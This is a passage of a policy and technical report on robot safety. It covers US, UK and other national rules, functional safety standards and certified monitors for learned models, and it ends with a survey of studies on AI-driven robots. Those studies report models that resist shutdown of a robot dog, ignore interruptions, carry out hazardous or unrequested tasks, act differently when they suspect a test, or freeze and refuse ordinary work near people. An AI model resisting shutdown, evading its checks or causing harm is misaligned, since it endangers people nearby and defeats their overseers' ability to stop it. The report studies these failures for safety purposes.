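The United States supports robot buyers mainly through the tax system. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including robots, in the first year. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, buying a $100,000 robot cuts that year's tax bill by $21,000, although the buyer could otherwise have claimed the same deduction over several years. The deduction does not depend on how carefully the robot was tested. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs.

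The US federal government had no national robotics strategy at the end of 2025, when Politico reported that it was considering an executive order on the subject. Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has called for a strategy coordinated between federal agencies and industry. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that she also wants financial incentives for small manufacturers, and voluntary safety standards led by industry rather than binding rules. Agility already has robots at customers' sites, so it would benefit from both the incentives and the voluntary standards.

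No US federal agency approves factory robots before sale, though the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical robots. A recognised private laboratory generally has to check electrical equipment used at work, mainly for the risk of fire and electric shock. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous home robot once it is on sale.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and has no authority over a robot's design. By the end of 2025 it had issued no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those requiring guards on dangerous machines and requiring workers to cut off a machine's energy before servicing it. Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the "general duty clause" of the 1970 workplace safety law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death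 or serious harm.

To win a case under that clause, OSHA has to show that the industry or the employer recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. Voluntary standards often supply this evidence, which gives them some legal force. If the national standard for industrial robots describes a crushing hazard and a safeguard against it, an employer can hardly claim that the hazard was unrecognised. This works much less well for walking robots that run on learned models, because there is little published agreement on their hazards or the remedies. The maximum fine for a serious violation in 2025 was 16,550 dollars, less than the price of many robots.

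Lawsuits are a bigger financial threat to makers. Workers' compensation laws generally stop injured workers from suing their employer, so they sue the robot's maker or installer instead, and can argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Damages can run to millions of dollars, and the worker's lawyers can demand the maker's internal documents, which may include test results that no regulator asked for. In most US states, following a voluntary standard helps a maker's defence but does not guarantee a win.

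The threat of lawsuits gives large, well-insured makers a strong reason to test their robots before sale, but the lawsuits themselves come only after someone has been hurt. The threat has less effect on a start-up with few assets, which may go bankrupt before a case ends. Lawyers also have to show that a safer design was possible or that the maker should have given a warning, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model moved an arm. Settlements are often confidential, so other companies may not learn from them.

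The EU has both liability law and checks before sale. Its member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product.

### The United Kingdom: two sets of rules

The United Kingdom's 2025 industrial strategy included 40 million pounds for hubs that help companies adopt robots. It set no target for the number of robots at work.

Machinery rules differ within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy confirms that the EU Machinery Regulation applies there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade. The AI omnibus's changes to that regulation also apply there, but the rest of the omnibus does not. According to a UK Government memorandum, the AI requirements for machines will come through the European Commission's delegated acts. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2008, which follow the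 older EU directive and contain nothing specific to machine learning, and it still accepts the CE mark.

From January, a maker that sells a robot with a self-evolving safety system in Belfast will need a notified body to assess it, but could still sell the same robot in Liverpool under the older rules. Makers that want to sell in both places will probably design for the stricter rules, so British workers may benefit from a European law that does not apply in most of their country. Makers that sell only in Great Britain do not have this reason to meet the stricter rules.

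### Six places side by side

The sums in this table cover different technologies and periods, so they don't show which government spends most on robots.

| Place | Public money | Robot target | Outside approval before sale | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to €1.3 billion for AI, data and robotics, 2021–2027 | None | Yes, for safety components that learn | Binding from 20 January 2027; AI requirements by August 2028 |
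| United States | Tax deductions; no national strategy at the end of 2025 | None | No, except medical robots and electrical checks | General workplace duties bind employers; robot standards are voluntary |
| United Kingdom | £40 million for robot adoption hubs | None | Northern Ireland follows the EU; Great Britain has no rule specific to learned systems | Binding machine safety law |
| China | State venture fund expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan for many technologies | Capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026 | None specific to humanoids | Humanoid standards are voluntary; nine mandatory ones proposed |
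| South Korea | 3.1 trillion won proposed for physical AI in 2027 | About 1,700 state-bought robots in 2027 | Electrical and radio checks; a certificate for pavement robots | Fence rule binds employers; humanoid guideline in draft |
| Japan | Up to 1 trillion yen for a home-grown AI model | 350,000 by 2030 (draft) and 10 million by 2040 | None specific to AI robots; certification planned | Fence rule binds employers; AI guidelines are voluntary |

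## How far do functional safety standards cover robots run by learned models?

Most of the places compared above rely on the same few international standards to waive a fence requirement, to presume that a machine meets legal requirements, or to show that an industry knew about a hazard. The standards give engineers a reliable way to rate sensors, switches and safety controllers. They do not yet cover how to stop a walking robot safely, and no published robot standard has a method for rating the neural network that chooses the robot's movements.

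### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a maker has to write one for the humanoid that carries boxes past a worker kneeling at a shelf. It would normally follow ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, in five steps:

1. List the hazards. The robot could walk into the worker, trap a hand between the box and the shelf, drop the box or fall over.
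2. Rate each hazard. The maker decides whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way.
3. Choose safety functions, such as a stop that triggers when a laser scanner detects somebody within two metres.
4. Assign each function a performance level from a to e. If the injury could be serious and people are often nearby, the function needs level d when they could avoid the robot and level e when they could not.
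5. Verify the result. Engineers add up the failure rates of all the parts, then cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging a sensor, to check that the robot still stops.

Choosing the required performance level leaves a lot to the maker's judgement. A standing worker can usually step away from a robot that walks at half a metre per second, which points to level d. A worker kneeling with their back to the aisle probably can't, which points to level e, where a tenth as many failures are permitted. A maker with a delivery date has a reason to assume the worker is standing, because level d is easier to meet.

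The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, limits this freedom by suggesting a level for almost every safety function. The defaults include level d for a protective stop and for a reduced-speed limit, and level c for the emergency stop button, which is a backup to the other measures, according to Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. The old edition required level d for nearly every safety function.

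### What the published standards cover

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, graded from SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Anything specific to robots |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine controls, graded from a to e | How a particular kind of machine should behave |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots (Part 1) and their installation (Part 2) | Hazards of moving around; places open to the public |
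| ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | People and robots sharing a workspace | Its content is now in ISO 10218-2 |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Industrial, medical and military robots, toys, and robots faster than 20 km/h |

Many industries base their own standards on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Its safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) permits the same range of failure rates as performance level d in ISO 13849, so manufacturers can combine parts rated under either standard.

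ISO 10218-2 now contains the rules that let a robot work without a fence. The robot can keep its distance from people, slowing down and stopping as they approach, or limit its power and force so that a collision does not injure them. For the second method, the standard limits both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter when a broad surface such as the robot's arm hits someone, and pressure limits matter for sharp edges, such as a tool or the workpiece in its gripper. The standard also distinguishes between a person who is pushed aside and one who is pinned.

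On 7 September 2026 the EU recognised both parts of ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive, so makers who follow them get the presumption of conformity. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027.

None of these standards was written for a humanoid robot in a warehouse. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a British manufacturing association's notice about a proposed new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. The robot's maker can still borrow from all three.

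### From one robot to ten thousand

A level d safety function may fail dangerously at an average rate between once in ten million hours and once in a million hours. For one robot that works 2,000 hours a year, the higher rate works out to one dangerous failure every 500 years.

China wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids. Working the same hours, they would run for a total of 20 million hours a year. Across all of them, a single type of safety function could fail dangerously about twice a year at the strong end of level d and up to 20 times at the weak end. Each robot has several safety functions, so the total could be higher. Most of these failures would not hurt anyone, because a failed scanner matters only if a person walks up to the robot before someone finds the fault.

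Engineers can usually estimate failure rates without waiting for failures. The maker of a switch knows how many times it can open and close before it wears out, so a designer can calculate the failure rate from that figure and the expected use. Without such data, the only direct evidence is operating experience. If a function fails once in a million hours on average, the chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A maker therefore needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million hours.

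Ten thousand robots would log those hours in about eight weeks. South Korea's first 20 humanoids would need 75 years at the same working hours, and the 1,700 robots it plans to buy for 2027 would need almost 11 months. This gives governments a safety argument for large fleets, but the hours count as evidence only if somebody notices and reports every failure, including a scanner that fails in an empty aisle. The software also has to stay the same, because hours logged with one version are weak evidence about the next.

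### Why a neural network does not fit the method

IEC 61508 separates random failures from systematic ones. Random failures happen when parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate how often they occur. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the design. Software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. The standard controls them through the development process, in which developers specify exactly what the program must do, review the code against that specification, and test each requirement.

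A vision-language-action model has no such specification. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that most of these models learn by copying demonstrations, often recorded while a person controls the robot remotely. Training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible by adjusting the model's parameters θ to maximise the sum of log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *l*) over all the recordings, where *a* is what the demonstrator did, *o* is what the robot observed and *l* is the instruction. The formula contains no rule such as "never swing a box at head height near a person". The model may pick up that habit if the demonstrators had it, but a reviewer has no requirement to check the model against.

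A learned model has no known failure rate. A relay fails at some average rate per hour wherever it is installed, but a model's mistakes depend on its input. Some robot models scored above 90% on a standard test, then zero after someone moved the objects slightly. Three million hours without incident in tidy warehouses would therefore be poor evidence that a model is safe in a cluttered one.

Engineers normally deal with unreliable parts by installing two of them, because two relays, for example, rarely fail at the same time. But two copies of the same neural network will miss the same kneeling worker in the same image. Networks with different designs can still miss the same things if they were trained on similar recordings.

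The third problem is frequent updates. A maker that updates the model every four weeks gets only about 1.5 million operating hours from a fleet of 10,000 robots before the next version arrives, half of what it needs. Updating less often would let the maker collect more hours on each version, but it would also leave known faults in the robots for longer.

### A simple monitor around a complicated model

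The usual approach is to leave the model uncertified and pair it with a certified safety controller. The model generates movement commands, while the controller uses its own sensors to measure the robot's speed, position, arm force and distance to the nearest person. If any of these crosses a fixed limit, the controller overrides the model and slows or stops the robot. The controller's rules are short enough for an assessor to read, and its parts have known failure rates.

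This design deals with all three problems. The monitor has a complete specification even though the model has none, and the maker can update the model without recertifying the monitor, as long as the limits and the hardware stay the same. A ministry that wants robots at work quickly has good reason to promote this design, because it lets makers develop the model quickly while taking more time and care over the safety controls.

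A safety monitor works only if it is independent of the learned model it checks. If both run on the same computer, a crash could disable both. If the monitor uses the model's cameras, a smeared lens could cause errors in both.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a language model only translates written safety rules into conditions that a program can check. Two computers then apply those conditions in parallel. The team describes the result as a path towards level d on inexpensive hardware. That would help small manufacturers, though a person should still check the translated rules, because both computers would apply the same mistranslation.

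### What the monitor cannot catch

Many humanoids cannot serve their purpose if they have to stay away from people. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the robotics executive Melonie Wise points out that a humanoid's main value is in touching things, which is very hard if the safety principle is never to touch anything. The problem is greatest for a care robot that helps someone out of bed. Such a robot has to rely on force limits, and the safe limit depends on what it is holding. A push that is harmless from a padded hand could cause a deep wound if the hand holds a screwdriver, and a monitor that measures only force cannot detect the difference. An engineer can assess an arm that always uses the same gripper, but a robot sold to pick up anything keeps changing the shape of its contact surface.

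The monitor must also detect where people are. A certified laser scanner detects that something is present, usually in a flat slice at a fixed height, so it may miss a worker's arm reaching down from a ladder. A learned detector can recognise the arm in a camera image, but using one makes a neural network part of the safety function again. In the EU, that could also require assessment by a notified body.

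The monitor also does not catch errors of judgement that stay within the limits it checks, such as leaving a box in front of a fire door.

Overly cautious safety limits also cause problems. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of robot models for industry, notes that safety mechanisms can reduce efficiency when they stop the robot too readily. A supervisor with a quota may then raise the limit or disable the scanner, much as staff at the Ansan factory in South Korea ran a robot with its guard door open. Detection that causes fewer false stops therefore improves safety as well as efficiency.

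### Why cutting the power is not safe for a walking robot

Every monitor needs a safe state to put the machine into. For most machines that state is "off". IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine but keeps the power on. Category 0 is the easiest to certify because it needs no working software.

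A dynamically stable robot falls over in a category 0 stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens tested how far ordinary certified equipment around such a robot can make it safe. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller radioed the robot a stop command, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

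The team compared this with a Siemens emergency-stop system for ordinary machines that reaches level e. The table gives its failure rates.

| Part of the stop | Ordinary machine | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Emergency-stop button and input | 0.9 | Can be rated in the same way |
| Decide | Safety controller | 5.0 | Can be rated in the same way |
| React | Two switches that cut the power | 1.5 | Walking software; no known rate |
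| Total | | 7.4 | Unknown |

On a fleet that runs 20 million hours a year, the ordinary system would fail dangerously about once every seven years. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for the humanoid, because the last part is proprietary software on a computer that is not built for safety functions. Siemens sells the equipment used for the first two parts, so it benefits from showing that they work, but the team states that it does not claim a rating for the whole system.

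A walking robot also takes time to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can tip it over. Ding and colleagues measured halts of 0.3 to 1 second, and estimated that the whole stopping sequence takes about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. ISO 13855, which governs where to place sensors such as light curtains, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The light curtain would therefore have to stand at least 1.76 metres from the robot, more than the shorter side of the cell, even before adding the distance that the robot itself might cover.

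The team also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. These twelve successes are encouraging but still compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22%.

### Teaching a robot to stop

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to estimate the chance that a G1 humanoid can stop safely. They simulated emergency stops from many moments in the robot's task and recorded which ones ended in a fall or a collision, concentrating on borderline cases because most moments are easy to judge. The monitor can halt the robot before it reaches a position from which it could no longer stop safely. The stop is meant to bring the robot to a "minimum-risk condition", a term from car safety, where it can mean pulling over to the roadside. For the G1 it means standing with both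 feet on the ground. The monitor is specific to one known task and environment, so a robot that changes jobs would need a new one.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller meant to stop a humanoid robot whatever it was doing. Two other trained networks independently estimate whether a stop is still possible. If both estimates are positive, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise its joints only resist movement, which softens the fall. The controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops that began from recorded human movements it had not been trained on. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds under 2 metres per second, and its limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. The two networks together wrongly approved about 4% of the stops that could not succeed.

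These results are good for research but far from what a level d function needs. If each of 10,000 robots made one emergency stop a week, the fleet would make about 500,000 a year. To keep failed stops to 20 a year, no more than one in 25,000 could end in a fall, whereas about one in 28 did in the simulation. Ordinary walking should be easier than the recorded movements, and China's recommended limit of 0.5 metres per second near people would keep robots well below the speeds where stopping becomes difficult. But nobody knows the failure rate of the networks that judge the stop, as with any other network. Ding and colleagues accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk without providing the evidence a certificate requires.

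Makers can avoid much of the problem by putting the robot on a wide wheeled base, which stays upright without power, so a category 0 stop is still available. Japan counts wheeled robots towards its target of 10 million. A government that wants robots deployed quickly could fund wheeled ones first for work near people and keep two-legged robots behind barriers until the standards cover them.

### The drafts for legged and humanoid robots

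The ISO standards specific to legged or humanoid robots are all unfinished. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that a guide for French buyers had reviewed five ISO texts on these robots and found that none had been published.

| Text | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, under consultation in June 2026 |
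| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft, still unpublished in September 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Safety requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| Industrial mobile robots, Part 1 | Robots that travel on the ground, except those that balance | Working draft |
| ISO 15066-1 | How much contact the human body can take | Project begun in June 2025 |

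ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, matters most for factory humanoids. It would apply to dynamically stable robots, whether they move on legs or wheels. Its definition of these robots includes the risk of losing balance without power, so designers following the standard would have to treat a power cut as a possible hazard. The document would cover all significant hazards in normal use and in misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. ISO's public summary gives no limits for falls or stopping distances, and a second part will cover installing the robots in workplaces.

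Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the drafting group wants to define safety outcomes and let each maker decide how to achieve them. This is sensible while nobody knows the best way to stop a two-legged robot, since a rule written around today's robots could block a better method. But an outcome such as "the robot must not endanger people when it stops" needs a test and a pass mark before an assessor can refuse a certificate.

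The draft's scope also has awkward gaps. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that an operator steers around a Chinese training site. It also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, so it would not cover a robot handling molten metal in one of South Korea's casting trials. A humanoid in a shop or restaurant needs a different standard because the public is present.

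Novanta says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would end in mid-2028. That is also the earliest that China's proposed mandatory standards could be ready. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. The text could therefore later help makers show that they comply with EU law. Robot makers have a large part in the work. Tech Briefs reports that the leaders of the US delegation include Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and the project leader, Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics.

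Missing standards slowed the deployment of humanoid robots less than Oitzman (2025) expected, because China's government gave its state firms another reason to proceed. In September 2025 an IEEE study group of more than 60 people published a plan for humanoid standards that called for a classification of robots, measures of stability and rules for interaction with people. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reported that the group's chair, Aaron Prather, expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman concluded that companies could not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027, and that the delay would reduce the pressure to rush them to market. Nine months later China ordered its state firms to deploy them by the end of 2026.

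The service robot standard is much closer to publication. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a revision that will replace the 2014 edition and cover commercial as well as personal use, including physical contact between robots and people. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) because it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The last complaint is misplaced, since ISO cannot enforce its standards and leaves that to governments. The first two are more serious because, without common limits and tests, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same care robot, and its maker would have an incentive to hire the more lenient one.

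### Can a standard certify the AI itself?

A separate ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence is trying to bring AI into functional safety. Its first result, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. It separates three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned detector that stops the robot for people is an example of the first, a vision-language-action model with a certified monitor around it is an example of the second, and Huang and colleagues' rule-translating language model is an example of the third.

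The committee is now turning the report into a technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It covers machine learning and how hacking could undermine safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and following it will be voluntary.

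This work could eventually help regulators most with the first use, where the EU's notified bodies have to assess learned safety components from January 2027. A detector has a narrow task, so engineers can write down what it must do and test it on thousands of images of people kneeling, crouching or half hidden behind shelves. Specifying everything a general-purpose humanoid should do is far harder. Assessors may therefore be able to approve a network that detects people long before they can approve one that controls a robot carrying boxes.

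The research that standards committees draw on is uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies of humanoid safety published between 2021 and 2025. Most concentrated on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions, and research was slow to take up the main safety standards. The review covers the amount of work, not its quality, so a well-studied subject may still lack what a regulator needs. For example, engineers have published a great deal on keeping legged robots upright and softening their falls, but Ding and colleagues found that this literature does not address how to certify a safe stop.

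## What alignment problems arise when an AI acts physically?

A robot can stay within every speed, force and distance limit that a certified monitor enforces and still cause harm through what its AI chooses to do, such as handing a child the wrong medicine.

Researchers study such choices in vision-language-action models and in general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A general-purpose model can run a robot as an "agent", receiving camera images and calling ready-made commands, such as picking up the object at a chosen point.

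### Harmless words in a dangerous room

"Close the microwave" is a safe instruction unless a cat is in the path of the door. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models on that scene and 90 other simulated household hazards, using three wordings of each instruction. It also asked each model, without giving it control of the robot arm, whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door near the cat was risky, but when it controlled the arm, it hit the cat despite planning to avoid it. The table gives the results for five of the twelve models.

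| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused when controlling the arm | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% |

Together, the twelve models caused harm in 37% of attempts and refused in 27%. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model's working notes never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The models misidentified the hazard or the victim in only 9%, so most of the harm came from models failing to use what they knew. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37% to 30%.

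The models did worst on poisoning tasks, with harm in 61% of attempts. In these tasks, the robot was asked to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against collision but not poisoning. A certified monitor would not catch this, because gently setting down a bottle breaks no limit on speed or force.

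The simulator counted harm when objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner or a medicine bottle within a child's reach. A bottle left there often hurts nobody, so the 37% is not an injury rate.

Tests on a real robot found a similar pattern, though. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, four of which sound ordinary, such as "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. The models refused 73% of the requests when they received them as text. Six of the models then controlled the grippers of a real two-armed robot, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. In 174 trials a model went along with the burner task and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these dangers in text. With only five tasks, the exact percentages depend heavily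 on which tasks the researchers picked, but the gap between text and action is too large to be explained by that choice.

A robot can also act dangerously while pursuing a harmless goal. In tests reported in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. That path would pass a conventional collision check because the cup touches nothing. Other studies have shown that people can deliberately induce some robot models to follow harmful instructions.

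### Demonstrations that teach the wrong goal

Robot models learn by copying demonstrations, each of which starts with an instruction and ends when the task is finished. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no example of a robot correctly doing nothing.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six models in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They ran each model on 200 starting scenes with an empty instruction, and the arm moved every time. Five of the six models completed a task nobody had asked for, in 30.5% to 94% of trials depending on the model. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the models. Training with examples of holding still worked better, but only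 one of the three models trained this way reliably kept its arm in place.

A certified controller could solve the simplest version of this problem by locking the arm until someone presses a start button. The lock would not help if the robot picked up a sentence from a nearby conversation and treated it as an instruction. When given impossible requests, two of the models in Jang's test still completed some other task in 61% to 73% of trials.

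Safe demonstrations can also make a robot more dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated tasks that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. As four models trained only on the safe task in each pair got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, and the pattern recurred on a real robot arm. The models had learned to finish the movement regardless of the object or where it went. Adding demonstrations of refusal helped, but the models tended to rely on surface cues and failed when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

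Rewards can go wrong in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score. Beijing's sample plan for robots that plug connectors into battery packs sets targets for success rate, accuracy and seconds per connection. If a developer built the score from those targets, it would not account for a worker's hand near the connector, so a model could raise its score by reaching past the hand faster. A monitor would catch the speed, but not a connector pushed into a damaged socket.

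### From simulation to the workplace

In the study by Sun and colleagues, simulation predicted refusal rates well when the models controlled the grippers (19% in simulation and 18% on the real robot), but less well when they commanded individual joints (31% and 41%). Refusals in the second case were higher on the robot partly because GPT-6 Astra often declined to touch a toaster that it could not confirm was unplugged.

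Simulation predicts a robot's behavior less well when people are present. Zhu and colleagues tested models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On the real arm, both models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, failed to move a cleaver safely around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife, and in many trials they didn't start. Not starting is safer than mishandling a knife near someone, but a site manager whose robot freezes whenever a colleague walks past has an obvious reason to rewrite its instructions.

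Overall, GPT-6.1 Sol caused actual or potential harm in 18% of its simulated runs and in 5 of its 13 runs on a real robot arm. Thirteen runs on a different set of tasks are too few to show that the real arm was more dangerous, but they give no reason to assume that the simulated rate also applies to the real arm.

A test on an empty floor can also overstate how well a robot works around people. In *Tripwire* (2026), a study of robot agents, the standard system completed 74% of tasks when nobody interfered and 31% when a person disturbed the work. Any contact with the person counted as a failure. A host firm in China that sets its own pass mark could pass a robot on an empty floor and learn little about how it performs during a busy shift.

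Models may also behave differently if they treat a scene as a test. Chang's team had to tell the models that the home was real, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it. Sun's team warns that models are likely to refuse more often when they suspect a test, so refusal rates in ordinary use could be lower than those the team measured.

A certified monitor is most useful when a robot moves to a new building. The monitor's limits on speed and force stay the same everywhere, provided its sensors suit the new site.

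### Actions that nobody can undo

Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water in one of Zhu's tests, and stopping the arm a second later would not have saved the phone. Stopping it that late also would not undo pouring hot soup over a resident's legs or throwing a ring into a waste bin.

The simulator in *HazardArena* records when a robot reaches a "commit" point, a position from which the harm is nearly irreversible, such as holding a metal object at the mouth of a power socket. If the robot then drops the object, an ordinary test would count the attempt as harmless because the task failed, but the commit measure counts it as a near miss.

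Even with software agents, a late stop can achieve little. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a telecoms firm's bot kept sending field technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. A robot's actions often can't be reversed, so they have to be checked beforehand.

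A certified monitor can block a dangerous action when engineers know in advance what that action is. On a packing line, it could keep the gripper closed unless the hand is above the box. Nobody can write such a rule for every object in a home. Freezing the robot may also be the wrong response, for example if it is holding a pan of oil over a flame.

Zhu's team instead had a second learned model review each task, each action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11% to zero in 276 simulated runs. Four models also caused no harm on the real arm, but each had only 13 runs, and zero harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. The reviewing model's failure rate is unknown, so it could not qualify for a performance level.

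### Yielding to a person who interrupts

When people change their minds while a robot is working, it may fail to follow the new instruction. *DeRail* (2026) tested five models, in simulation and on a real robot, by changing the instruction partway through a task. In one set of simulated kitchen tasks, the model π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time when the change came after 10 steps, but 34% of the time when it came after 25. On a harder set, no model succeeded more than 1% of the time when the change came at the latest point tested. A gripper close to a block tended to pick up that block, because in nearly all the training recordings a hand that near an object goes on to grasp it. Even after the researchers trained a model on the instruction "remain still", it often kept moving towards the object.

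A model trained never to do a task may still finish one that is already under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots trained, using several existing methods, not to turn on a stove. Some of the resulting models never turned it on when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but did so nearly every time they took over from an ordinary model that was already reaching for the knob. Others abandoned a forbidden task but dropped the bottle they were carrying.

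The team then trained a model to hold its position from any point in a forbidden task. This cut completion after takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no drops, but the method works only where holding still is safe. *VITA-E* (2025) similarly inserted the word "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks and trained the model to respond with a dedicated halt signal.

A robot shouldn't obey every interruption. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that people misremember where things are and suggest actions that cannot work, so a robot that accepts every correction may replace its own mistake with theirs. "Stop" and "do this instead" therefore need different rules. A robot on a stable base can obey a stop command from anyone, because a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, but it should check a new instruction before acting on it.

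A model may also resist shutdown because it is focused on its task. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model controlling a robot dog as it patrolled a room with a shutdown button. After someone pressed the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

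These results don't show that the model wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier software-only test by Palisade and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the researchers stated that shutdown took priority. But a robot that resists shutdown while a worker is trapped against a shelf is just as dangerous whatever its motive.

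A certified monitor handles a model's interference with its own shutdown well if the stop button is wired to the monitor. The model Palisade tested could interfere because the shutdown ran through software it could access. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, concludes that nobody can assure a stop from inside an agent, and recommends outside layers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A spoken "stop" normally passes through the model, so a warehouse worker with both hands full has less protection than one beside a button. Walking robots are also difficult to stop without a fall.

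### One update, many robots

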